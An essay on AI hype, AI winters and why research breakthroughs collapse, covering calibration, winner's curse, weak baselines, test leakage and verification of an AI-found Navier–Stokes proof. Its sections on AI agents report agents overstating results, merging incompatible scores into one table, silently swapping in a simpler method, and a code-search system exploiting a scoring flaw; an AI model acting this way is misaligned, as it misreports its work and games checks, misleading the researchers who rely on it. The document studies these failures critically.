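# Repeated hope and failure in AI research, and how they affect judgement about progress

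## Breakthroughs that collapse: definitions and history

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Its researchers have announced large advances ever since. Many have lasted, but others failed under closer testing. Governments and companies cut their support twice, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 2000, because so many promises had gone unmet. Researchers call such a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations an AI winter. Hope and failure also occur in the same sequence inside single laboratories, often within weeks, when a promising experiment turns out to mean much less than its researchers believed.

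### Apparent breakthroughs and how they fail

An apparent breakthrough is a result that its authors or their colleagues consider a large advance before anyone independent has checked it. Some pass the check. An apparent breakthrough collapses when researchers discover that the result was an error, was much smaller than claimed, or does not hold outside the original test.

A claimed breakthrough can collapse completely or only in part. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model (a program that produces text) with a new method, and the model's score on a mathematics test rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If a colleague finds that the scoring script counted blank answers as correct, and the corrected score is 60, nothing remains of the result. If the script is sound but the team repeats the training ten times and gets an average of 62, the method helps a little and the 75 was a lucky run. If every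 repetition gives 75 but the model still scores 60 on a fresh set of problems of the same difficulty, the gain on the original test is real and large but doesn't carry over to the new problems.

Failure to extend, the last of these, is the hardest to notice because repeating the original test seems to confirm the result. It is also the most common in the history of AI. In 1954 a machine from Georgetown University and IBM translated Russian into English before an audience of journalists, and newspapers wrote of a "bilingual machine". The translation was real, but the machine had a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers had chosen the 49 sentences. Twelve years and about $20 million later, an American review committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the funding stopped.

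Slow progress differs from collapse because a forecast can miss its date by decades while the results behind it stay sound, as happened with computer chess. Fraud differs too, because someone who invents data knows that there is no breakthrough. Public hype is what newspapers, companies and funders claim for a result, which can be far more than the researchers themselves believe. In practice, the line between hype and honest belief is blurred. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that in the years before the first AI winter, his colleagues felt unable to promise DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, less in a new proposal than in the previous one, so they promised more. After several rounds, it is hard to know how much of the exaggeration they believed.

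### Calibration and three forms of overconfidence

Whether someone believes too strongly in a result is a question of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a researcher makes fifty claims, each with 80 per cent confidence, about forty should prove true. If only twenty-five do, she is too confident. One failure is weak evidence of overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong about one in five of the claims she holds with 80 per cent confidence. Most famous forecasts about AI came without a probability, so nobody can score them this way.

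Overconfidence, in turn, is a name for three different errors. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them because the psychological literature had been treating them as one:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance too high. A student believes that he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, and he got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others. A student thinks her score is the best in the class when half the class did better.
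- Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. Asked for the length of the Nile, and for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains it, people give ranges that are too narrow. Across such questions the right answer falls inside the range less than half the time.

The distinction matters because one error can increase while another decreases. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score yet believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose someone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is unexpectedly hard and she gets 2. She senses that it went badly, but that sense is unreliable, so a reasonable guess at her score lies between what she expected and what she felt, say 3. This is an overestimate. She knows even less about how the other quiz takers did, so her guess for them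 stays closer to 5, say 4. She therefore thinks she is below average, even if everyone else also got 2. Overprecision is more persistent than the other two errors, and clear cases of its opposite are rare.

All of this evidence comes from quizzes and similar tasks. If the pattern carries over to research, which is very hard, we would expect scientists to overrate their results, but not necessarily to think themselves better than their rivals. We would also expect the ranges in their forecasts, including those for dates, to be too narrow.

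### The first hopes, 1957 to 1974

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, invented the perceptron, a room-sized machine that learned from examples and sorted images using 400 light sensors. The US Navy demonstrated it in 1958. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July that year. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the same newspaper as saying that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt made a milder forecast, that the perceptron might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages.

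Perceptrons fell short of these hopes partly for mathematical reasons. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold *t*. Training adjusts the weights, but no weights make it output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. For either input alone to produce a "yes", both weights must exceed *t*. For a "no" when both inputs are off, where the sum is zero, *t* cannot be below zero. The two weights together then exceed 2*t*, and therefore *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about limits of this general kind, and mainstream work on the machines faded.

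By then, most of the field had instead put its hopes in programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were the leading figures, and Simon set out their expectations in a 1957 lecture, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon cited a program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs had learned to tell two printed characters apart, designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and played a fair game of checkers. He conceded that such examples were "still very few", but predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics would take seriously. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would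 take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Beyond the ten years, he foresaw machines that could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the prediction had first appeared. Simon gave the reference and added that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He has a point about chess, since a machine did beat the champion, though much later than he predicted. His inference from a handful of programs for narrow, well-defined tasks to a machine with the range of a human mind is harder to defend, and others made it too. Mitchell collects several examples. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines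 would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robot of science fiction in ten or fifteen years, and a few years later Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. These are the forecasts people remember, and they may not be typical of their time, which is one reason Luke Muehlhauser's later review of old forecasts is useful.

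The best-known verdict on this period came from James Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge who worked outside AI. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain, asked him for a personal view of the field, and he spent two months on it. The council published his survey with replies from researchers, some of them in AI, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill wrote that most of the people he consulted were themselves disappointed, and that public claims had gone further than most of them had ever believed.

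Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying possibilities has to consider every combination of choices. With ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 combinations and a ten-step problem has ten billion. A method that does well on a toy problem, such as stacking blocks on a table, can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one, and faster computers help very little. The general methods that had excited people had not worked on larger problems. The programs that did succeed on practical problems contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

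Lighthill's assessment holds up well as a diagnosis of 1972 but was uneven as a forecast. He called machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach" and considered the large sums already spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted. Both technologies later became everyday products. His caution is still understandable, because respected scientists wrote to him that same year saying that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s.

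British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Funding also shrank in the United States, only partly because of scientific failure. From 1969 Congress required DARPA to fund work with a military purpose, and open-ended AI research did not fit that requirement well. DARPA also felt deceived by a speech project at Carnegie Mellon University, whose system understood spoken English only if the speaker used a particular word order.

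Scholars dispute how deep this first winter was. The historian Thomas Haigh, in "There Was No 'First AI Winter'" (2023), found that the main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership nearly tripled while grants to a few large laboratories fell. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos has also criticised the idea of a "winter".

### Expert systems and the second winter

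The next wave, expert systems, built on what had worked in DENDRAL. These programs contain a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. One of them, XCON, which Carnegie Mellon researchers developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company an estimated 40 million dollars over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. Governments funded more ambitious work. In 1981 the Japanese trade ministry set aside 850 million dollars for the Fifth Generation project, which was to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative.

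Some researchers who remembered the 1970s were uneasy. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a panel on whether expectations had grown too high, held at the field's main American conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing a worst case in which, five years on, the American initiative collapses, the Japanese project and every start-up fail, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said that some already called this the "AI Winter", but added that he did not think the scenario, or even a milder version of it, very likely. Popular accounts tend to treat the warning as a prediction and wrongly credit it to two other speakers, Roger Schank and John McDermott.

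Schank was gloomier. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the panel. He now worried about the large companies that had set up AI groups with staff who barely knew the subject. When those groups failed to deliver, he expected company presidents to complain to senior government officials. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, thought government funding would probably continue.

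The worst case nearly happened. Expert systems proved brittle, making gross mistakes when a situation differed from those their designers had foreseen. Mitchell attributes this to missing common sense, which human experts use without noticing, so it never made it into the rules. The rule lists were also expensive to maintain. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, mainly because ordinary workstations had become good enough to replace them, so this was more a commercial failure than a scientific one. A new director at DARPA dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut the AI budget sharply. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with its main goals unmet. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

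### The exception that came back

Neural networks, the descendants of the perceptron, are an exception to the history so far, which seems to favour the sceptics. Researchers knew even in the 1960s that a network with several layers could overcome the limits of a single-layer perceptron, but nobody knew how to train one. The idea came back into favour in the 1980s because of backpropagation, a training method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The networks of the 1980s and 1990s disappointed again, because they did well on small examples but did not scale up to complex problems.

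In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition competition with about half as many errors as the runner-up. Its basic idea was decades old. Mitchell attributes the change to huge collections of web data, fast parallel chips and better training techniques. Neural networks now underlie nearly every prominent AI system, including those that translate languages and hold conversations.

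A collapse can show that a method does not work with the data, computers and training techniques of its day. Someone who concluded in 1995 that neural networks were a dead end could cite two failures but was still wrong. This does not mean that failed ideas usually return. Expert systems have not regained anything like their old role, and an observer in 1995 could not have predicted from the record of failures alone which of the two approaches would recover.

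The evidence is weak that new technologies recover almost automatically after a period of disappointment, as a popular picture suggests. Gartner, a consultancy, has published this pattern since 1995 as its "hype cycle", a curve that climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment and then rises gently to a plateau of productive use. *The Economist*, in "Artificial intelligence is losing hype" (August 2024), tracked breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence. It found that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

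The history of AI winters does not show that another is coming. In 2021 Mitchell blamed the repeated disappointments on four fallacies in how people think about intelligence, and judged that the cycle of springs and winters would probably continue. No winter had come by October 2026, and progress since 2024 has been fast. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20 per cent. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in advanced mathematics, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's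 "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" reported that it had reached 97.6 per cent by September 2026, on a corrected version of the set.

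## Why a first result can look better than it is

When a laboratory tests many ideas, some useless ones will pass by luck, and colleagues hear mostly about the ideas that passed. A false breakthrough can therefore happen without fraud or unusual carelessness.

### How many successes are real

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 5 work, though nobody knows which. Its test detects a working idea 80 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5 per cent of the time. On average, 4 of the 5 working ideas pass, and so do 4.75 of the 95 useless ones, so only about 46 per cent of the ideas that pass actually work. The laboratory can reduce the problem by running a second, independent test on every idea that passes.

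| | Working ideas | Useless ideas | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Passed two independent tests | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

The jump comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here a pass is 16 times as probable for a working idea as for a useless one (80 divided by 5). Each independent pass multiplies the odds by that ratio. The odds that an idea works start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. One pass raises them to 16 to 19, a little worse than even, and a second raises them to 256 to 19, or about 13 to 1. But the second test also wrongly rejects, on average, 0.8 of the 4 working ideas that passed the first.

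The second test helps this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose half of the useless ideas that passed did so because of a bug in the scoring script, and the second test uses the same script. Those ideas always pass again, and the share of real successes rises only to 56 per cent.

These figures are invented, and real laboratories rarely know their own. But the chance that a promising result is real depends heavily on the share of ideas that work, which is presumably lower for ambitious ideas. If only 1 idea in 100 works, an idea that passes one test has a 14 per cent chance of being real. Ambitious ideas therefore need the most checking, because their results would matter most if true and are less likely to be real.

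Researchers also try the same idea many times with slightly different settings. A useless idea tested ten times independently will pass at least once 40 per cent of the time. If the laboratory tested all 100 ideas ten times each and reported only the best result for each, about 38 useless ideas would pass alongside the 5 working ones. Much of this selection is unintentional, because researchers look for bugs after a poor result but often don't after a good one.

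### The best of many attempts

Choosing the best of several results also exaggerates the size of a gain. If a laboratory tests 20 equally good variants of a training method, and random noise in each score has a standard deviation of about one point, the best score will be on average 1.9 points above the variants' true level. With 5 variants the figure is 1.2 points, and with 100 it is 2.5. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking result among many to owe part of its lead to luck. When the laboratory runs the winner again, the lead disappears on average, because the new noise is no more likely to raise that variant's score than any other's.

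The variants usually differ in true quality. If those differences are about as large as the noise, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average is real. So we should expect even a good method to lose some of its lead on a retest, and the drop alone does not show that the method is worthless.

Some of the noise in machine learning results comes from training. A neural network starts from random values and is trained on examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one program ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average results looked as if they came from different methods.

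A language model's test score varies between runs because the model generates its words partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by running the same models 20 times with different random seeds on popular mathematics tests. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two equally good models tested once each would often differ by 7 points, and published gains were often smaller than that.

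A retest of recent models under the same conditions, averaging over ten random seeds on the smallest tests, found that most of the gains credited to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, shrank to little or nothing. Some models that had improved on AIME 2024 did much worse on the 2025 edition. Models trained on worked solutions kept their gains more reliably. The models were mostly small and open, so the result does not cover the largest commercial systems.

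### Real gains with the wrong explanation

A gain can hold up across any number of random seeds and still mislead if the comparison is unfair. The usual cause is a weak baseline, the existing method against which researchers compare a new one. Researchers may spend months improving a new method and only an afternoon on the old one. One example comes from metric learning, which trains programs to place similar images close together. Papers in that field claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods over a decade old. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave old and new methods the same network and equally careful tuning in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), and the newer ones were barely more accurate. Some of the earlier papers had used a stronger network for the new method, and some had used the test data to choose their settings.

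Even with a fair baseline, researchers can credit a gain to the wrong cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) studied a common way of training language models in mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, gained 29.1 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When the researchers gave out the rewards at random, the model still gained 21.4 points. When they rewarded wrong answers, it gained 24.1.

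The same random rewards did little for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had mainly brought out habits the Qwen model already had. One was reasoning by writing computer code, which the model did in about 65 per cent of its answers before this training and more than 90 per cent after. Anyone who had tested a new reward only on this model would have seen a large, repeatable gain and could easily have attributed it to the reward.

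Leaked test data may be part of the explanation. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which can include the problems that researchers later use to test them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed the Qwen model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. It reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half of them, but almost never for problems published after its release. When the researchers trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. This supports leakage over the idea that training brought out useful skills the model already had, although both may have contributed.

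A faulty scoring program can also make a first result look better than it is. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Within about a day, outside programmers had tried some of them and found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of 150 times was three times slower than the standard code.

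Sakana withdrew the claims and explained that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation program. As the outside programmers reconstructed it, a kernel could reuse memory where the standard code had left the right answer, so a kernel that did almost no work looked correct and extremely fast. The company had not planted the flaw or known about it. However, a system that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to find such flaws, because a candidate that exploits one scores higher than a candidate that does the full computation. A more thorough search is more likely to find them, so it needs a more reliable scorer.

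### AI agents that report success

Laboratories now also use AI agents, language-model programs that plan and carry out long tasks, to run experiments and write up the results. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested such agents on five well-received conference papers from 2025. The researchers removed each paper's new method from its code but left the data, baselines and scoring scripts. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then had to invent its own method. It made three attempts at each task and beat the baseline in one of the 15.

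Even that success was mixed. The task, explaining a model's decisions about data that change over time, had two measures. The agent scored 0.589 on one, beating the 0.463 of the human researchers' withheld method, but 0.525 on the other, below the baseline's 0.573.

These runs also show how much better an agent's best attempt can look than its average. The agent averaged 76 per cent of the withheld method's score when only the best of three runs on each task was counted, but 39 per cent when all three were. On a task where a program has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4 per cent and its mean was 30.8 per cent, both below the 86.8 per cent scored by the baseline it had from the start.

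The agents often described their work more favourably than their scores justified. In a reinforcement learning task, one agent wrote that returns, the measure of success, "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. Later it said its pipeline was in a "strong state" with an average return of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent made these remarks after changing the code or launching a job, without a measurement to support them.

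Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Code, had to match images with captions in both directions. One configuration found the right caption 79.0 per cent of the time but the right image only 0.1 per cent of the time. A second scored 79.26 per cent for images and 0.1 per cent for captions. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of one method, though no single configuration could produce both. The researchers caught this and discarded the result, but someone who saw only the agent's table would have had little reason to doubt it.

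Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to take four ideas in machine learning from conception to finished paper with as little human help as possible. Three failed. In one, the planned training was too slow, so the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler one and presented this as more efficient. A good score would then have been evidence for a method nobody had proposed to test. The agents also kept testing a new idea when their version of the baseline performed 95 per cent below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

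The agents in this project also declared success after clear failures and called ordinary work the "first ever" of its kind. According to Trehan and Chopra, this was partly because the agents that judged an experiment read summaries written by the agents that had run it, not the raw logs, so one optimistic summary could affect every later step. They suspect a deeper cause is training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this.

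The fourth idea did become a paper, which reported that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules did not work well. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it after review by three AI systems and a human expert. The conference also accepted 47 of the 253 other valid submissions. So the agents could produce a sound negative result, at least with people checking the claims and toning down the drafts.

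Both projects are small, with five tasks in one and four ideas in the other, and both used models from 2025. Newer models are much more capable, and we can't infer from either project how often they overclaim. Even a low rate could matter, because agents make it easy to try many ideas. At the error rates in the first example, 10,000 ideas would yield 475 false successes, and agents could write a confident report on each of them.

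### Checks before belief

Running the winner again is the simplest defence against luck. The laboratory chooses its best variant, repeats it with fresh seeds, and reports only the repeats. Because the new runs played no part in the choice, the winner's curse does not affect them. The laboratory still needs enough repeats, because averaging *n* runs divides the noise only by the square root of *n*. If single scores vary by 5 points, it takes 25 runs to bring the noise down to 1 point. That is feasible for a small model but not for the largest training runs, so laboratories usually repeat a smaller version and assume that the result carries over.

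A weak baseline or a leaked test distorts every run in the same way, so repeating the experiment with new seeds does not fix it. The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, ideally by a colleague who wants the baseline to win. Test problems written after the model's training data were collected guard against leakage. Running a sham version of the method, like the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, shows how much of a gain would have appeared anyway. When an AI agent does the research, somebody also has to check its report against the raw output, as Trehan and Chopra recommend.

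Independent replication can catch errors that the original team would probably repeat. The outsiders who tested Sakana's kernels used their own measurements, so the flaw in the company's scorer did not affect their results. They could run their tests quickly because Sakana had published the kernels. When a laboratory announces a result but keeps the model and code private, outsiders can do little more than judge whether the claim is plausible.

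All these checks come after a result exists, when a researcher may already want it to be true. With a registered report, a journal reviews the question and the planned method before there is a result, and agrees to publish the answer whatever it turns out to be. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

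Some of that gap may have other causes. Researchers may choose registered reports for questions they consider doubtful, and many of the reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings. But even in the reports of original studies, only about half of the hypotheses were supported. It is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96 per cent of the time, so selection probably explains much of the difference.

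Machine learning researchers have hardly tried the format outside workshops, and in a field that changes every few months they may not wait for a journal to approve a plan. A laboratory can still write down the measure, the baseline, the number of seeds and the score that would count as failure before the run. This takes an hour or so and makes it harder to decide afterwards that some other measure was the important one.

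### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

These checks work differently in mathematics, as a claim from 2026 shows. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an unreleased model had found a proof that a flow can do this. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, growing thinner and faster, in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows.

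In an ordinary experiment, the way OpenAI got this result would be grounds for suspicion. The company set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and several others. When they solved a question about fluids without viscosity, it moved agents to the related Navier–Stokes problem. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once, and the answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. Outsiders cannot repeat the search because they do not have the model. Mathematicians also had reason for caution because in 2025 OpenAI staff had announced solutions to Erdős problems that turned out to be in the literature already.

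Most of this does not matter for a proof, however, because other people can check it without repeating the search that found it. Choosing the best of many attempts is misleading when the test lets some bad ones through. If a check passes almost no false proofs, one is unlikely to get through by luck, even after many attempts.

OpenAI supplied such a check by publishing the written proof together with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. This check is close to the second independent test in the earlier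 example, but has a far lower rate of false passes.

But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explains. OpenAI arranged such a check for a later result about the theory behind the forces inside atoms. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

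A Lean check also does not automatically cover the paper that comes with the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example. They wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the resulting sound proof of a true theorem, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

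Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. A later bound on the effect of pressure also differs between the paper and the Lean code, in both its statement and its proof. They argue that the Lean code does not verify the written proof and that the paper needs the same review as any other, but they do not claim the proof is wrong. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem concerns all possible texts, and people can still check this one.

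OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. According to the same article, Hansen himself thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. The theorem therefore probably still holds despite the mismatch, but the Lean code does not verify the proof in the 166-page paper, as it had appeared to.

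Human checking has been slow. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he thought nobody had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". Mathematicians interviewed two weeks later for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. In early November they were still trying to follow the argument. The Clay Institute's own test is slower. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a millennium prize math problem*, it requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

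On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as a stronger result than OpenAI's. If this second proof holds, it also settles the version that OpenAI addressed, because the official statement allows the force to be zero. In late November, however, nobody outside the team had reported checking it, and the two mathematicians had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

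As far as public reports showed by December 2026, nobody had found an error in OpenAI's Lean proof or checked the whole written argument by hand. It was reasonable to have high confidence in the theorem, but not yet in every step of the paper. OpenAI's failed attempts at the other Millennium problems are only weak evidence about what the system can do, because the company moved agents off those problems early. They do not make the theorem any less likely to be true.

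## What one success shows about general progress

Suppose that a result survives every check. The gain is real, the baseline was fair, and outsiders have repeated the experiment. It is still a result about one task, but researchers and journalists often draw a much larger conclusion from it: that machines are now closer to general intelligence, the ability to do most of the mental work that people can do. Written out in full, the inference has four statements:

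1. The system does X.
2. X lies on a path to general ability.
3. The rest of the path is like the part already covered.
4. Therefore general ability is nearer.

Replication and fair baselines support only statement 1. Statement 2, the path premise, is false if the system does X by a trick that is useless elsewhere. Statement 3, the continuity premise, is false if a later part of the path needs an idea nobody has had yet. In that case, the system may be a step along the path without general ability being any fewer years away. The first-step fallacy is to treat any success as a step on a path to general ability without showing that the path exists.

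### A program that "understood" English

In the 1960s Daniel Bobrow of MIT wrote STUDENT, a program that solved algebra problems stated in English. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined its method in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). STUDENT cut each sentence into pieces at words such as "times", "of" and "equals", replaced the pieces with variables, and tried to solve the resulting equations. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently and tried again. The method worked because the pieces of an algebra problem have to form equations with a solution, a constraint that ordinary conversation lacks. STUDENT read the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

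Bobrow carefully defined what he meant by understanding. A program understood a subset of English if it accepted sentences from that subset and answered questions about what they stated. Dreyfus objected that a machine would then understand English if someone told it "You are on" and it answered "Yes" to "Are you on?" Marvin Minsky dropped the definition when he wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that STUDENT "understands English", and he went on to speculate about machines that improve themselves. Bobrow too described his program as "a first step toward natural language communication with computers" and expected much more sophisticated systems to follow, but according to Dreyfus none had done so five years later.

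STUDENT solved algebra word problems. Bobrow had chosen algebra because the restriction made language easier to handle by removing most of the ambiguity that makes ordinary English hard for a machine. STUDENT's success was therefore poor evidence of how well a program could handle the rest of English.

### Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus

Dreyfus took the fallacy's name from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who worked on machine translation and spoke of the "fallacy of the successful first step". Bar-Hillel mainly objected to the continuity premise. He thought early success gives no assurance about later steps, because a serious obstacle may lie ahead. In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), he argued that computers could take over parts of translation and save translators a great deal of time, but he did not think they could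 do the whole job well.

Bar-Hillel sometimes doubted that there had been a first step at all. At a symposium in England in 1958, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", presented the Advice Taker, a proposed program that would reason with common sense. The forum post *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing* quotes a journal article on the debate that followed. Bar-Hillel complained that McCarthy's example left out obvious considerations, such as that a taxi might be cheaper than driving. He did not believe that any program could pick out the facts relevant to an arbitrary problem from all the others in the universe. He said the gap between plan and execution was so large that he still needed persuading "that even the first step" had been taken.

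Dreyfus went further and attacked the premise that a narrow success is a step on the path to general intelligence. He argued that people grasp a situation as a whole and only then, if they need to, break it into parts. The programs of his day started from isolated facts and rules. If he was right, a better program of that kind would be no closer to human intelligence. Mitchell repeats an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said that calling such programs progress was like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

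Dreyfus also noticed a circular defence of the path premise. Thomas Evans had written a program that solved the geometric puzzles in intelligence tests (A is to B as C is to which figure?) about as well as an average tenth-grader. Minsky felt sure that all reasoning by analogy uses rules of the same general kind. If people reason that way, improving the program should bring it closer to human reasoning. But Dreyfus could find no support for Minsky's assumption except that AI's prospects would be good if it were true.

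Both critics had better reasons for requesting evidence than for predicting failure. Programs now translate ordinary text between many languages, often well enough that nobody edits the result. If nobody has shown how to get from an early success to the final goal, that is a good objection to a forecast of success, but it does not show that the goal is impossible to reach.

### Names that assume the conclusion

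A researcher can assume the path premise without noticing, simply by choosing a name for part of a program. Programmers use such names, or mnemonics, as reminders of what each part is for. In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later warned of an "AI Winter", called names that bring in the premise "wishful mnemonics". According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, they were one of three mistakes by AI researchers that his paper concentrated on.

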